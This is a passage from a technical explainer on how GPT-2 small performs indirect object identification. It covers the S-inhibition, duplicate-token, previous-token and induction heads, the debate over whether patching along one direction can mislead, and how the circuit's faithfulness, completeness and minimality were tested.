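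The score was mostly noise for whole heads. Pairs that clearly interact in experiments often scored no higher than random pairs. Splitting each OV matrix into 64 components with the singular value decomposition made the results much clearer. Each component reads from one direction in the residual stream and writes to another. One component of head 8.6 scored five standard deviations above the average with name mover 9.9, and the other S-inhibition heads showed the same pattern.

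Next, Merullo and colleagues deleted these components from the weights one at a time and measured how much more head 9.9 attended to the IO name than to S1. Deleting one component usually reduced this gap by 7% to 14%. The exception was head 7.3, whose component had little effect when deleted alone.

They also replaced the whole output of head 8.10 with a vector along the direction that its main component writes to, varying the vector's size and sign. On 200 prompts, half with each name order, this controlled whether head 9.9 avoided the first or the second name. The same change helped when John came first and hurt when Mary came first. The vector came from the weights, not the prompt, so it could not have carried either name. This is good evidence that a position signal can work independently of the token signal, and that one number is enough to represent it.

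### How patching one direction can mislead

A signal with two values is a natural target for methods that search for a single direction. One such method is distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction until swapping activations along it has a chosen effect on the model's output. Let $a_A$ and $a_B$ be a component's activations on prompts A and B, and let $v$ be a direction of length 1. Patching from A into B along $v$ gives

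$$a_B^{\text{patched}} = a_B + \left(v^\top a_A - v^\top a_B\right) v$$

The part of the activation along $v$ comes from prompt A, and everything else stays as it was on prompt B. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed on the IOI task that the model's answer can change as intended even when $v$ is not where the model stores the information.

They explain the problem with a tiny network. From an input $x$ it computes three hidden values, $(x, 0, x)$, and its output is twice the second value plus the third, so the output is always $x$. They call the first value disconnected because it varies with the input but has no effect on the output. They call the second dormant because it would affect the output if it changed, but it is always zero. Only the third value carries the input to the output.

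Suppose the input is 1 and we patch from a run with input 5, along the direction halfway between the first two hidden values, $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$. The hidden values change from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(3, 2, 1)$, and the output becomes $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$. The patch appears to work perfectly, even though neither of the two values carries the signal to the output in a normal run. This happens because the disconnected value differs between the two inputs, and patching along $v$ uses that difference to change the dormant value.

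Each MLP layer in GPT-2 small has 3,072 hidden values, which a matrix reduces to 768 before they are added to the residual stream. At least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden activity, or three quarters, are therefore disconnected from the MLP's output.

Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find one direction for the order of the names in each of two places at END, both between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers. The first place was the hidden layer of the MLP in layer 8, which isn't part of the 2022 circuit, and the second was the residual stream after layer 8. They patched between prompts that differed only in the order of the names, such as "Mary and John … John" and "John and Mary … John". The table shows the percentage by which each patch lowered the logit difference and, in brackets, the share of predictions that flipped. A drop of more than 100% means that the model prefers the wrong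 name on average.

| What they patched | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | −8% (0.0%) | 123.6% (54.8%) |
| The direction from DAS | 46.7% (4.2%) | 140.7% (74.8%) |
| Only its connected part | 13.5% (0.2%) | 127.5% (63.1%) |
| Only its disconnected part | 0% (0.0%) | 13.9% (0.4%) |

For the MLP, patching one direction removed almost half of the logit difference, but patching the whole layer slightly raised it. Most of the effect also disappeared without the direction's disconnected part, which can't influence the output by itself. When the MLP's weights were replaced with random numbers, a direction could still be found and its effect was even stronger, so such a direction can't be evidence of something the layer has learned.

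In the residual stream, all the tests gave consistent results. Every direction there is connected to at least one later head, so "connected" here means readable by the three name movers' queries. The direction DAS found had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the one to which the name movers' attention is most sensitive, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. The S-inhibition heads also write along the direction DAS found. This supports the 2022 account of the position signal and shows that DAS can find a real one.

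### The reply from the developers of DAS

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) rejected the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argued that these directions reflect how a network represents information, and they saw no reason to expect a real representation to avoid the disconnected dimensions.

They argued that the test also rejects correct directions. In the tiny network, the third hidden value is the correct direction. When they patched along only the part of it that affects the output, they got an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would count this direction as an illusion too.

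However, the 1.8 depends on a choice of scale. The readable part is shorter than the original direction, and they used it without rescaling it. The patching formula requires a direction of length 1. Rescaling the part to that length gives an output of 5, but the misleading direction then gives 5 as well. The network has only one output, which depends on only one direction, so the test can't distinguish between any two candidates. Makelov and colleagues had themselves called the distinction artificial in this example, because rotating the axes of the hidden layer would swap the roles of the directions. In GPT-2, such a rotation would have to mix the activations of separate components, such as an MLP and the residual stream.

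Wu and colleagues also objected to measuring the effect by logit difference, because a patch can halve it without changing a single answer, for instance by lowering the right name's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025. The MLP direction flipped only 4.2% of predictions, which they consider a null result. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that logit difference is the better measure for a single component, since several components usually contribute to the answer and three with this effect would together flip it.

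When Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment, they got the swapped answer in about 70% of cases with the residual stream and 4% with the MLP, and concluded that the MLP carries hardly any information about the order of the names. The two groups agree about the circuit but disagree about whether the weak MLP result shows a danger in the method or a failed search. The result with random weights suggests a danger in the method, at least for anyone who relies on the logit difference alone. Comparing the direction with the whole component would have exposed the problem here with almost no extra work.

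In the reply, Wu and colleagues also trained a direction on each head in layer 8 separately, and none of these directions produced the swapped answer. When they used all the heads together, leaving out 8.6 or 8.10 reduced the effect most, which fits the 2022 circuit. But those two heads together, without the others, produced the swapped answer less than 20% of the time, compared with about 48% for the layer's full attention output. They concluded that the position signal is spread over many heads.

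Counting flipped answers may overstate the spread because it hides partial effects. A head could remove a third of the logit difference on every prompt and still score zero. Merullo and colleagues changed where head 9.9 attends using head 8.10 alone. But they measured attention and could choose the size of the vector, while Wu and colleagues used only values that occur on real prompts.

### Why the heads attend to S2

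It's much less clear why the S-inhibition heads attend to S2. Wang and colleagues list these attention patterns among the things they don't understand.

Path patching may have shown no significant effect through the S-inhibition heads' queries partly because of the choice of counterfactual. ABC prompts have the same grammar as IOI prompts. If an S-inhibition head attends to the subject of the last clause, its query should be similar on both, and replacing one query with the other will change little.

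Heads 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9 raised the logit difference through the S-inhibition heads' keys at S2. They attend to the first "John" or the token after it, though less sharply than the main heads that detect the repetition. Wang and colleagues guessed that they amplify the position signal. Two of the main heads, 0.1 and 3.0, lowered the logit difference through the keys, although they raised it through the values.

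Grammar can't be the whole explanation either, because when an extra sentence repeats Mary's name, the S-inhibition heads also attend to that second "Mary", which isn't the subject of the last clause. They seem to respond to repeated names in general, but no experiment has separated this from the effect of grammar. The attention also appears to depend on many components with small effects, and a search that keeps only large effects is poorly suited to finding them.

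## Duplicate token, previous token and induction heads

GPT-2 small detects the repeated name at S2, the second "John", in two ways. Duplicate token heads attend from S2 to S1, the first "John". Induction heads attend from S2 to S1+1, the token after the first "John", which they can find because previous token heads have already marked it as following "John". The duplicate token and induction heads write their results into the residual stream at S2, where the S-inhibition heads read them.

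### How path patching found the heads

The S-inhibition heads attend to S2, but the information they move to END depends on the position of S1, so some earlier head must have brought information about S1 to S2. To find it, Wang and colleagues patched the path from each head's output at S2 to the S-inhibition heads' values. Patching four of the heads clearly lowered the logit difference. Two of them, 0.1 and 3.0, attend from S2 to S1, and the other two, 5.5 and 6.9, attend from S2 to S1+1.

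The second pattern was already known from induction heads, which depend on a head in an earlier layer. Wang and colleagues looked for this earlier head by patching paths to the keys of heads 5.5 and 6.9 at S1+1. Heads 2.2 and 4.11 had the largest effects, and both attend mainly to the previous token. Earlier research had also described a version of the mechanism in GPT-2 that works through the induction heads' queries, but patching the paths to the queries at S2 had no significant effect.

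Knocking out each group shows roughly how much it contributes. The table gives the logit difference with every head outside the circuit already knocked out. For the complete circuit, it is roughly 3. The groups include three weaker heads (0.10, 5.8 and 5.9), described below.

| Group | Whole group removed | One head of the group left in place |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token (0.1, 0.10, 3.0) | 0.60 | 1.90 (0.1), 1.66 (0.10), 1.05 (3.0) |
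| Induction (5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9) | 0.97 | 2.12 (5.5), 1.46 (6.9) |
| Previous token (2.2, 4.11) | 1.31 | 2.28 (4.11), 1.75 (2.2) |

Removing the previous token heads damages the circuit nearly as much as removing the induction heads, as expected if the induction heads depend on the previous token heads. The two routes don't seem to be redundant, because removing either one lowers the circuit's logit difference by more than half. The full model may be more robust, because it has other heads that could compensate.

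### The induction mechanism

In 2021, Elhage and colleagues described induction heads in small transformers with attention layers but no MLPs. These heads continue patterns from earlier in the text. If the text contains [A][B] and later [A] again, an induction head makes [B] more likely as the next token. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give the example of "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N". GPT-2 splits "Nathan" into "N" and "athan". After "N" alone, it assigns probability to several common endings, such as "athan" and "ancy", but after the full example it assigns a much higher probability to "athan".

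In the IOI example, [A] is "John" and [B] is "went":

1. At "went", a previous token head attends to the first "John" and writes into the residual stream that the previous token was "John".
2. At the second "John", an induction head forms a query that looks for positions with this mark.
3. The key at "went" contains the mark, so the induction head attends there.
4. The head copies information from "went" to the second "John".

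In ordinary text, the fourth step would raise the probability that "went" comes next.

The difference between the two routes is easy to see in the formula for attention. Leaving out normalisation, the score that a head at position $i$ gives to position $j$ is $x_i^\top W_{QK}\,x_j$. A duplicate token head needs this score to be high when $x_i$ and $x_j$ come from the same token. For an induction head, $x_j$ also includes what the previous token head wrote at $j$, which is about $W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}\,x_{j-1}$ if that head puts nearly all its attention on the previous token. This adds the term

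$$x_i^\top\, W_{QK}^{\text{ind}}\, W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}\, x_{j-1}$$

to the score. The induction head works if this term is high when the tokens at $i$ and $j-1$ are the same. Researchers call this key composition, a term that *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) credits to Elhage and colleagues.

The induction mechanism needs at least two layers. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) points out that [B] and the second [A] share no information at first, so one layer has to copy information about [A] into [B]'s position before a later layer can match it to the second [A]. A duplicate token head compares two copies of the same token, so it can work in the first layer without this step, as head 0.1 does.

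Induction heads attracted attention because they seem to explain part of in-context learning, a model's ability to predict better by using what came earlier in the prompt. According to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), removing them damages this ability in small attention-only models, and they appear abruptly during training, at the same time as the ability sharply improves. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tested Qwen2.5 models on synthetic token sequences. When it set the outputs of all induction heads to zero, the models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters predicted at chance level, and the 3-billion-parameter model did only somewhat better. Removing the same number of other heads made little difference.

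Newer architectures also have separate previous token and induction heads. *Through the Bottleneck* (2026) classified the 192 heads of a model that computes its keys and values from a compressed vector. The previous token heads were in layers 1 to 5, and all five induction heads were in layer 12. In masked diffusion models, which fill in blanks using the text on both sides, *Induction in Both Directions* (2026) found two first-layer heads that perform the first step of induction. One attends to the token on the left of the blank and the other to the token on the right. In the run the paper examined most closely, removing either head hurt induction more than removing any other first-layer head.

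### Scores on repeated random tokens

A head that attends from the second "John" to the first might be responding to grammar, or to names in particular. To test whether the heads do the same thing elsewhere, Wang and colleagues used the same repeated random sequences as for the name movers, 100 tokens followed by the same 100. Three averages of the attention weights $A_{i,j}$ then measure the three roles:

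$$\text{previous token score} = \text{mean}_i\; A_{i,\,i-1}$$

$$\text{duplicate score} = \text{mean}_{i>100}\; A_{i,\,i-100}, \qquad \text{induction score} = \text{mean}_{i>100}\; A_{i,\,i-99}$$

The token 100 places back is the earlier copy of the current token, and the token 99 places back followed that copy.

Heads 2.2 and 4.11 had the two highest previous token scores of all 144 heads. Heads 0.1 and 3.0 were among the top three for the duplicate token score, and 5.5 and 6.9 were among the top five for the induction score. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) also require an induction head to copy, meaning that it raises the logit of the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 were among the 20 heads that did this most, which is a fairly loose standard because 20 is about a seventh of the model's heads.

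There are large gaps between the scores that the ranks don't show. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026) recomputed the scores in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, using 128 sequences and leaving out the rarest tokens.

| Score | Highest-scoring heads | Heads with this role in the IOI circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate | 0.5 (0.703), 3.0 (0.660), 0.1 (0.133), 7.1 (0.045) | 0.1, 3.0 |
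| Previous token | 4.11 (0.988), 3.7 (0.533), 6.8 (0.490), 2.2 (0.485) | 2.2, 4.11 |
| Induction | 5.1 (0.936), 5.5 (0.927), 6.9 (0.925), 7.10 (0.914), 7.2 (0.849) | 5.5, 6.9 |

Head 4.11 is almost a pure previous token head, but 2.2 fell from the top two to fourth place, perhaps because of the different choice of tokens. Head 0.1 ranks third for duplicates, with an average of only 13% of its attention on the earlier copy and most of the rest on the current token. Yamagiwa and colleagues also measured how much attention each head puts on the current token, averaged over the whole sequence, and 0.1 scored 0.918. This is compatible with its role, since the current token matches itself and a head that attends to matching tokens will attend to it too. But the result confirms that role less strongly than "among the top three" suggests.

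A high score also doesn't mean that a head is in the circuit. Head 0.5 has the highest duplicate score and 5.1 the highest induction score, yet neither had a large effect when Wang and colleagues patched the paths to the S-inhibition heads' values. The scores measure only where a head attends, not what it writes or whether a later head uses its output. These heads may also attend differently when the repeated token is a name in a sentence.

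### The fuzzy heads

The three weaker heads, which act through the S-inhibition heads' keys, spread their attention more widely. Wang and colleagues therefore called 0.10 a fuzzy duplicate token head and 5.8 and 5.9 fuzzy induction heads. Head 5.8 attends to S1+1 more than to any other token except the first in the prompt, but with a weight below 0.1. Head 5.9 also attends to tokens before S1.

None of the three ranks in the top ten for its role in the scores Yamagiwa and colleagues computed, and they replaced 0.10 with 0.5 in their list of duplicate token heads. That is reasonable in a study of how heads behave in general, but it would be a mistake for IOI, because 0.10 contributes a lot to the task. In the knockout table above, a circuit with 0.10 as its only duplicate token head reaches 1.66, compared with 1.05 for a circuit with only 3.0.

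The mismatch probably arises because head 0.10 specialises in names. Wang and colleagues found that on web text it mostly attended to the current token, but if that token was a repeated name, it attended to the earlier occurrence. Random tokens contain few names, so the test misses this behaviour.

Heads 5.8 and 5.9 matter less. To show that they contribute, Wang and colleagues first removed the two negative name movers, which raised the circuit's logit difference to 4.07. Removing 5.9 as well lowered it to 3.33, and removing 5.8 instead of 5.9 lowered it to 3.83.

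Later summaries often omit the distinction between fuzzy and ordinary heads. For instance, the list that Haklay and colleagues used to grade their automated researcher groups 0.10 with 0.1 and 3.0, and describes all three as heads that detect duplicates. An agent that found 0.10's broader behaviour on ordinary text could look wrong when graded against this list.

### Evidence that the heads send a position

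Both pairs of heads attend to places that depend on where the first "John" is, so their outputs could contain its position. Wang and colleagues suspected that these heads were the source of the position signal that the S-inhibition heads pass on to the name movers.

To test whether the duplicate token and induction heads send information about the repeated name's position or about the name itself, researchers replaced these heads' outputs with outputs from other prompts. When the repeated name first appeared in a different position in the other prompt, the logit difference fell by at least 88% as much as when they patched the S-inhibition heads directly. When the other prompt had different names in the same positions, it fell by less than 8% as much. The heads therefore send information about position and almost none about which name it is.

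This makes sense because the S-inhibition heads attend to S2. The token there is "John", so they can read the name without any earlier head that compares tokens. But the position of the first "John" can't be determined from the second "John" alone, so that information has to come from elsewhere.

The test treats the heads as a group, so it doesn't show how the work divides between the two routes.

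### Looking inside the weights

Wang and colleagues listed several checks they left out for lack of time. For the duplicate token heads, they wanted to test whether the QK matrix gives a high score whenever two tokens are the same, and whether the OV matrix copies positional embeddings. For the induction heads, they wanted to confirm copying and key composition from the weights, as Elhage and colleagues had done in smaller models.

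Two studies from 2026 fill in part of this. Yamagiwa and colleagues measured how far the space that one head writes to overlaps with the space that a later head reads from. Each head in GPT-2 small writes to a 64-dimensional subspace of the 768-dimensional residual stream, and its query, key and value matrices each read from another. The projection kernel (PK) compares two of these subspaces through the 64 angles $\theta_i$ between their best-matching directions:

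$$\text{PK} = \sum_{i=1}^{64} \cos^2\theta_i$$

It is 64 when the subspaces are identical, 0 when they have nothing in common, and about 5.3 on average for two random subspaces.

Some of the largest overlaps in the model were between the output of previous token heads, including 4.11, and the keys of induction heads, as key composition predicts. But the output of 4.11 also overlaps strongly with the keys of many other heads, which makes this evidence less specific. The result was cleaner in a small two-layer model, where the overlap was large only between two previous token heads and the strongest induction head.

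The links from the duplicate token and induction heads to the S-inhibition heads don't appear among the highest values, even though path patching shows that these links matter. The measure may be unsuited to them because it counts all 64 directions equally, so a signal that uses only one or two directions can add no more than 1 or 2 to the total.

Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, took a finer approach. They trained a second set of parameters to rewrite each weight matrix $W$ in GPT-2 small as a sum of simple pieces:

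$$W x \approx \sum_c g_c\,(v_c^\top x)\,u_c$$

Each piece $c$ reads from one direction $v_c$ and writes to one direction $u_c$, and the gate $g_c$ switches it on for only some tokens. Each of the 72 matrices has 6,144 pieces, and the important ones were labelled by looking at the text that activates them. The standard example about Mary and John was then followed from head to head.

In head 3.0, the piece that contributed most to the attention from S2 to S1 was active mainly on the token "John". Deleting this piece from the query and key weights greatly weakened that attention, so the head works as a collision detector, at least for this name. The head's output also included a piece that marks repeated tokens. To check this interpretation, Cao and colleagues used random sequences whose second half was a shuffled copy of the first. No other piece of the head responded more strongly to the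 repeats.

The shuffling varied the distance between the two copies, so this piece seems to signal that a token is a repeat, not how far back it first occurred. Cao and colleagues didn't look for positional information in the head's output, so the check on positional embeddings is still missing. They also used only one IOI prompt, so they could have missed a piece that depends on the order of the names.

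Each step of the second route was also visible in the weights. Head 4.11 read "John" and wrote a signal at "went" marking it as a token that follows a name. Part of this output specifically marked tokens that follow names like John, James or Joan. In head 5.5, the attention from the second "John" to "went" depended mostly on a query piece for names and a key piece for tokens that follow a name. Deleting these two pieces removed the induction pattern.

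However, "and" also follows a name in this prompt, "Mary", so the two pieces in 5.5 can't explain why the head attends to "went" instead. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that they found no piece for "the token after John" and suggest that a decomposition with more pieces might reveal one. So far, analysis of the weights has confirmed that 5.5 uses what 4.11 writes, but not that it performs the exact match that defines an induction head.

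They also traced the next link, to S-inhibition head 8.6. The repeat marker from 3.0 and the induction output of 5.5 were among the strongest inputs to two pieces of this head's value matrix. Both pieces respond to names and pronouns, and more strongly the second time one appears. This agrees with the path patching results from 2022, which came from a quite different method. The evidence is limited because the calculation ignores normalisation between layers, and because the deletions tested only where heads attend, not whether the model still answers "Mary".

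### Why an induction head can act as a pointer

Induction heads are known for predicting the next token, but in IOI they seem to play a different role. After the second "John" they would predict "went", which is not the answer, but the S-inhibition heads use the induction heads' output as a clue to where the first "John" was. Wang and colleagues describe this as communication by pointers, in which heads share the location of a piece of information instead of the information itself. They did not investigate how the induction heads produce the pointer, and they acknowledged this gap.

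The position where the induction heads write explains part of the puzzle. Their output goes into the residual stream at S2, so any direct push towards "went" affects the model's prediction of the word after the second "John". The answer to the IOI prompt depends on the logits at END, which the output at S2 can affect only through later heads, so the two uses don't conflict.

Ordinary copying may even produce the pointer. The token at S1+1 is "went" in the ABBA example and "and" in the BABA one, so a head that copies that token will write something different for each order of the names. This fits Kissane and colleagues' finding that the position signal depends heavily on the word "and". If so, the induction heads do the same thing in IOI as anywhere else, and the S-inhibition heads have learned to use a side effect of the copying. But the duplicate token heads read from S1, not S1+1, so they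 would need another way to distinguish the two orders.

Researchers could test this idea by changing only the token at S1+1 and keeping the names in the same order. If copying is the source of the pointer, the output of heads 5.5 and 6.9 should change with the token, and the S-inhibition heads should respond as if the name had moved.

### What the label "induction head" leaves out

A head named after its attention pattern can seem better understood than it is. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues measured how much such names leave unexplained in a case that should have been easy. Their model, trained on web text, had two layers of eight heads and no MLPs. Head 0.0 was clearly a previous token head, and heads 1.5 and 1.6 clearly showed induction patterns.

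They stated the standard account of induction as three claims about what the two induction heads use, and tested them by path patching on 100,000 passages. For each claim they measured the proportion explained, where 0% means the claim does no better than ignoring the induction heads.

| Claim | Proportion explained |
|---|---|
| The value at [B] depends only on the token [B] | 64.1% |
| The query at the second [A] depends only on that token | 48.7% |
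| The key at [B] gets its information only through the previous token head | 53.3% |
| All three together | 28.2% |

So the standard mechanism explained only slightly more than a quarter of the two heads' contribution to the model's predictions. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues then added paths to the explanation in three stages.

First, they noticed that several heads in the first layer attend to their own position and pass on a transformed copy of the current token. The induction heads could have learned to read that copy as well as the original. Allowing for this raised the total to 48.6%. It greatly improved the results for the claims about values and queries, but barely changed the result for the claim about keys.

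The keys seemed to need more context. Another first-layer head, 0.6, attends to several recent tokens, which would let the model match a longer sequence, such as [A1][A2], before predicting [B]. Including the last three tokens raised the proportion explained to 55.2%.

Other work supports the idea that induction heads match more than one token. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) studied small transformers trained on synthetic sequences in which the next token depends on several previous ones. Their induction heads gave some weight to every earlier context that partly matched the current one, and more weight to closer matches. The resulting predictions resemble those of a classical statistical technique that combines the frequencies of longer and shorter sequences.

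For the third stage, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues looked at the individual tokens where their account went wrong. In an article that mentioned the Newport Folk Festival and then the Newport Jazz Festival, the original model wrongly predicted "Folk" after the second "Newport". The patched model was less prone to this error, so it was missing some of the original's induction. It also did worse than the original at predicting the word "Newport" when it came up again, which no pattern of the form [A][B]…[A] accounts for.

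They attribute this to a second behavior of head 1.5, which they call parroting. Whatever the current token is, the head attends to tokens that are likely to come up again, such as "Brazil" or "UFC", and makes them more likely. Their results for separate groups of tokens support this. Without parroting, the account explained about 76% of the effect where induction was useful, but only about 46% where an uncommon word from earlier in the text appeared again. Adding the paths that parroting would need raised the overall figure to 73.5%.

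If two heads in a two-layer model are this complicated, the heads in GPT-2 small are probably no simpler. There is some direct evidence that their roles overlap. The ten heads with the highest induction scores in the ranking by Yamagiwa and colleagues include the name movers 9.6 (0.437) and 9.9 (0.458), the backup name mover 10.1 (0.474) and the negative name mover 10.7 (0.367). On random text, each of these four heads puts more than a third of its attention where an induction head would.

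## Testing the whole circuit

The experiments so far tested the groups of heads separately. To find out whether the groups together account for the behaviour, Wang and colleagues ran GPT-2 small with only the circuit's 26 heads working normally. The table lists these heads, from those that detect the repeated name to those that write to the output.

| Role | Heads | Active at | Attend mainly to |
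|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | S1+1 | S1 |
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | S2 | S1 |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | S2 | S1+1 |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | END | S2 |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | END | IO |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | END | IO |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | END | IO, S1 or S2, depending on the head |

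Each head belongs to the circuit only at the position listed in the third column. For example, the test keeps head 9.9's normal output at END but replaces its output at every other position with its average over ABC prompts with the same template. For the 118 heads outside the circuit, the test replaces the output with this kind of average at every position. The MLPs run as usual, so the test can't show which MLPs the task needs.

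### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Let $M$ be the whole model, $C$ a proposed circuit, and $C \setminus K$ the circuit without the heads in a set $K$. $F(C)$ is the average logit difference over IOI prompts after researchers knock out every head outside $C$. Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for a good circuit.

A circuit is faithful if it performs about as well as the model, so that this gap is small:

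$$|F(M) - F(C)|$$

It is complete if the two still perform alike after losing the same heads. For every set $K$ of heads in the circuit, this gap should be small:

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

It is minimal if every head matters in at least some situation. For every head $v$ in the circuit, there should be a set $K$ of other heads for which this change is large:

$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$$

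A simple example shows why faithfulness isn't enough. Suppose a model has two separate chains of heads, A and B, and either chain can produce the answer alone. The logit difference is 4 if at least one chain is intact and 0 otherwise. The model also has an idle head that never affects the answer.

| Proposed circuit | Faithfulness gap | Largest completeness gap | Minimal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain A | 0 | 4 | Yes |
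| Chains A and B | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Chains A and B and the idle head | 0 | 0 | No |

Chain A alone is perfectly faithful, even though it leaves out half of the mechanism. Knocking out chain A in both the circuit and the model reveals the omission. The circuit, now empty, scores 0, while the model still scores 4 because of chain B.

The example also shows why the minimality test needs the set $K$. When both chains are present, removing one head from chain A changes nothing, because chain B still works. If chain B is already missing, removing that same head lowers the logit difference from 4 to 0. Removing the idle head changes nothing, whichever other heads are missing.

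Wang and colleagues added the completeness test because of the backup name movers, which take over when the main ones are removed. Chen and colleagues found that OR connections on IOI in GPT-2 small typically link components in nearby layers, so the redundancy mostly lies within single steps of the algorithm rather than whole chains of steps.

Faithfulness is the special case of completeness where $K$ is empty, so a complete circuit is always faithful. The definitions don't set thresholds for "small" or "large", so researchers have to decide what counts as passing.

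### How the circuit did in 2022

The faithfulness gap was 0.46 and the model's logit difference was 3.56, so the circuit kept 87% of the logit difference. This percentage varies even within the paper, since an appendix reports a logit difference of 2.62 for the intact circuit, or 74% of the model's. The two figures may come from different samples of prompts.

Completeness was harder to test. A circuit of 26 heads has $2^{26}$ subsets, or about 67 million, and each one requires running both the circuit and the model on many prompts. Wang and colleagues chose subsets in three ways:

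- They drew ten subsets at random.
- They removed one whole role at a time, such as all the S-inhibition heads.
- They searched for subsets that made the gap as large as possible. The search started with no heads removed, and at each step it drew ten random heads from the circuit and removed one of them. They ran it ten times.

The gaps were small for the random subsets and for whole roles, but the greedy search found subsets with gaps of up to 3.09, almost as large as the model's logit difference. After these removals, the circuit's performance is no longer a useful guide to the model's. The circuit therefore passed only the easier checks, and ten random subsets out of 67 million are a weak test.

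Wang and colleagues couldn't interpret the subsets the search found, because each mixes heads with different roles. One contains the negative name mover 10.7, the induction head 5.5 and both previous token heads. All four published subsets include at least one induction head and at least one previous token head. This may mean that the model has other ways of detecting the repeated name that the circuit leaves out. Several heads outside the circuit show strong induction patterns on random text, but Wang and colleagues didn't test in their 2022 paper whether these heads explain the gap.

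For minimality, Wang and colleagues found a suitable set $K$ for each of the 26 heads. The next table gives the smallest and largest effects in each role as percentages of the model's logit difference of 3.56. These are calculated from the logit differences in their appendix.

| Role | Smallest effect | Largest effect |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token | 13% (3.0) | 37% (0.1) |
| Induction | 7% (5.8) | 32% (5.5) |
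| Previous token | 12% (2.2) | 27% (4.11) |
| Negative name mover | 22% (11.10) | 26% (10.7) |
| S-inhibition | 5% (7.3) | 22% (8.10) |
| Name mover | 6% (9.6) | 10% (9.9) |
| Backup name mover | 1% (9.0 and 11.9) | 12% (11.2) |

Every head changed the logit difference by at least 1%. These percentages don't rank the heads by importance, because the set $K$ differs from head to head. Name movers have low scores because other heads compensate for them. When Wang and colleagues removed 9.6 after the other two name movers, the logit difference rose from 1.91 to 2.11. The score for 9.6 is still 6%, because the formula uses the absolute value of the change.

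A 1% effect is an easy threshold to meet, especially when researchers can look for the set $K$ that makes a head matter most. For heads 9.0 and 11.9, the change was from 0.45 to 0.41, in a circuit that had already lost its name movers and negative name movers. The result makes it unlikely that many of the heads are irrelevant, but it's weak evidence that these two matter.

### A smaller circuit with a better score

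Wang and colleagues also tested a "naive" circuit of 13 heads: the three name movers, the four S-inhibition heads, and two each of the induction, duplicate token and previous token heads. It leaves out all the backup and negative name movers.

This circuit had half as many heads as the full one and a faithfulness gap of only 0.1, compared with 0.46. By faithfulness alone, it would be the better explanation. The gap is probably small because leaving out the negative name movers raises the logit difference, while leaving out heads that support the right answer lowers it, and the two effects cancel out.

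Incompleteness was much easier to detect in the naive circuit than in the larger one. Removing random heads or whole roles from both the model and the naive circuit was enough to leave the model performing far better than the circuit. But the greedy search found similarly large gaps for both circuits. The 13 additional heads therefore made the explanation more robust to ordinary removals but did not fix the worst cases.

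Researchers still use the three criteria. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) applies them to the heads that let a model learn labels from examples in its prompt. A circuit of 79 heads kept about 60% of the model's margin in favour of the right label. A circuit of 189 heads did better than the intact model, with a margin of 0.89 compared with 0.55 on one type of label.

A circuit that outperforms its model is also unfaithful, since the aim is to explain what the model does. The IOI circuit outperforms GPT-2 small on some other prompt wordings. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) reports that the circuit scores far higher than the model when the prompt repeats both names.

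### What the average hides

The 87% is a ratio of averages, so errors in opposite directions can cancel out. Researchers could instead calculate a percentage for each prompt and then average the percentages. The two methods can give very different results:

| | Model | Circuit | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 75% |
| Prompt 2 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1,000% |
| Average of the logit differences | 2.05 | 2.0 | 98% |
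| Average of the percentages | | | 538% |

The circuit is wrong on both of these invented prompts, yet the ratio of averages is almost perfect. The average of the percentages depends almost entirely on the second prompt, because the model's logit difference there is close to zero.

Both problems occur with the real circuit. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, averaging the percentages gave substantially higher scores than the original method, and a few prompts had scores of tens of thousands of percent. Scores also varied widely among typical prompts, with an interquartile range of up to 50 percentage points, so the circuit is unfaithful on many individual prompts even though it is faithful on average.

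### How the choice of ablation changes the score

The same study repeated the faithfulness test with small changes to the method, each of which another researcher might reasonably have chosen.

| Change to the test | Circuit's score |
|---|---|
| Test individual connections instead of whole heads | Higher |
| Use activations from one ABC prompt instead of an average | Lower |
| Ignore the token positions specified for each head | Lower |
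| Average over more ABC prompts | Higher |
| Use BABA prompts instead of ABBA prompts | Higher |

A circuit can be tested by its heads or by its connections. In the original test, a head in the circuit keeps its normal output, and every later component receives it. For example, the S-inhibition heads receive the output of the previous token heads, even if the proposed explanation includes no such connection. A test of connections is stricter because each head's normal output reaches only the components it connects to in that explanation, and all others receive the ABC version.

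Wang and colleagues described their circuit as connections between heads at particular positions, so testing those connections there matches their explanation best. This test gave a median score well above 100%. If they had used it in 2022, they would have had less reason to trust the circuit and might have looked for different heads.

If an explanation specifies connections or token positions, the test should use them, but other choices depend on what the researcher wants to explain. For example, zero ablation also tests how the model determines that the next word should be a name, while replacing activations with their averages over ABC prompts tests only how it chooses between names. A faithfulness score is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the ablation.

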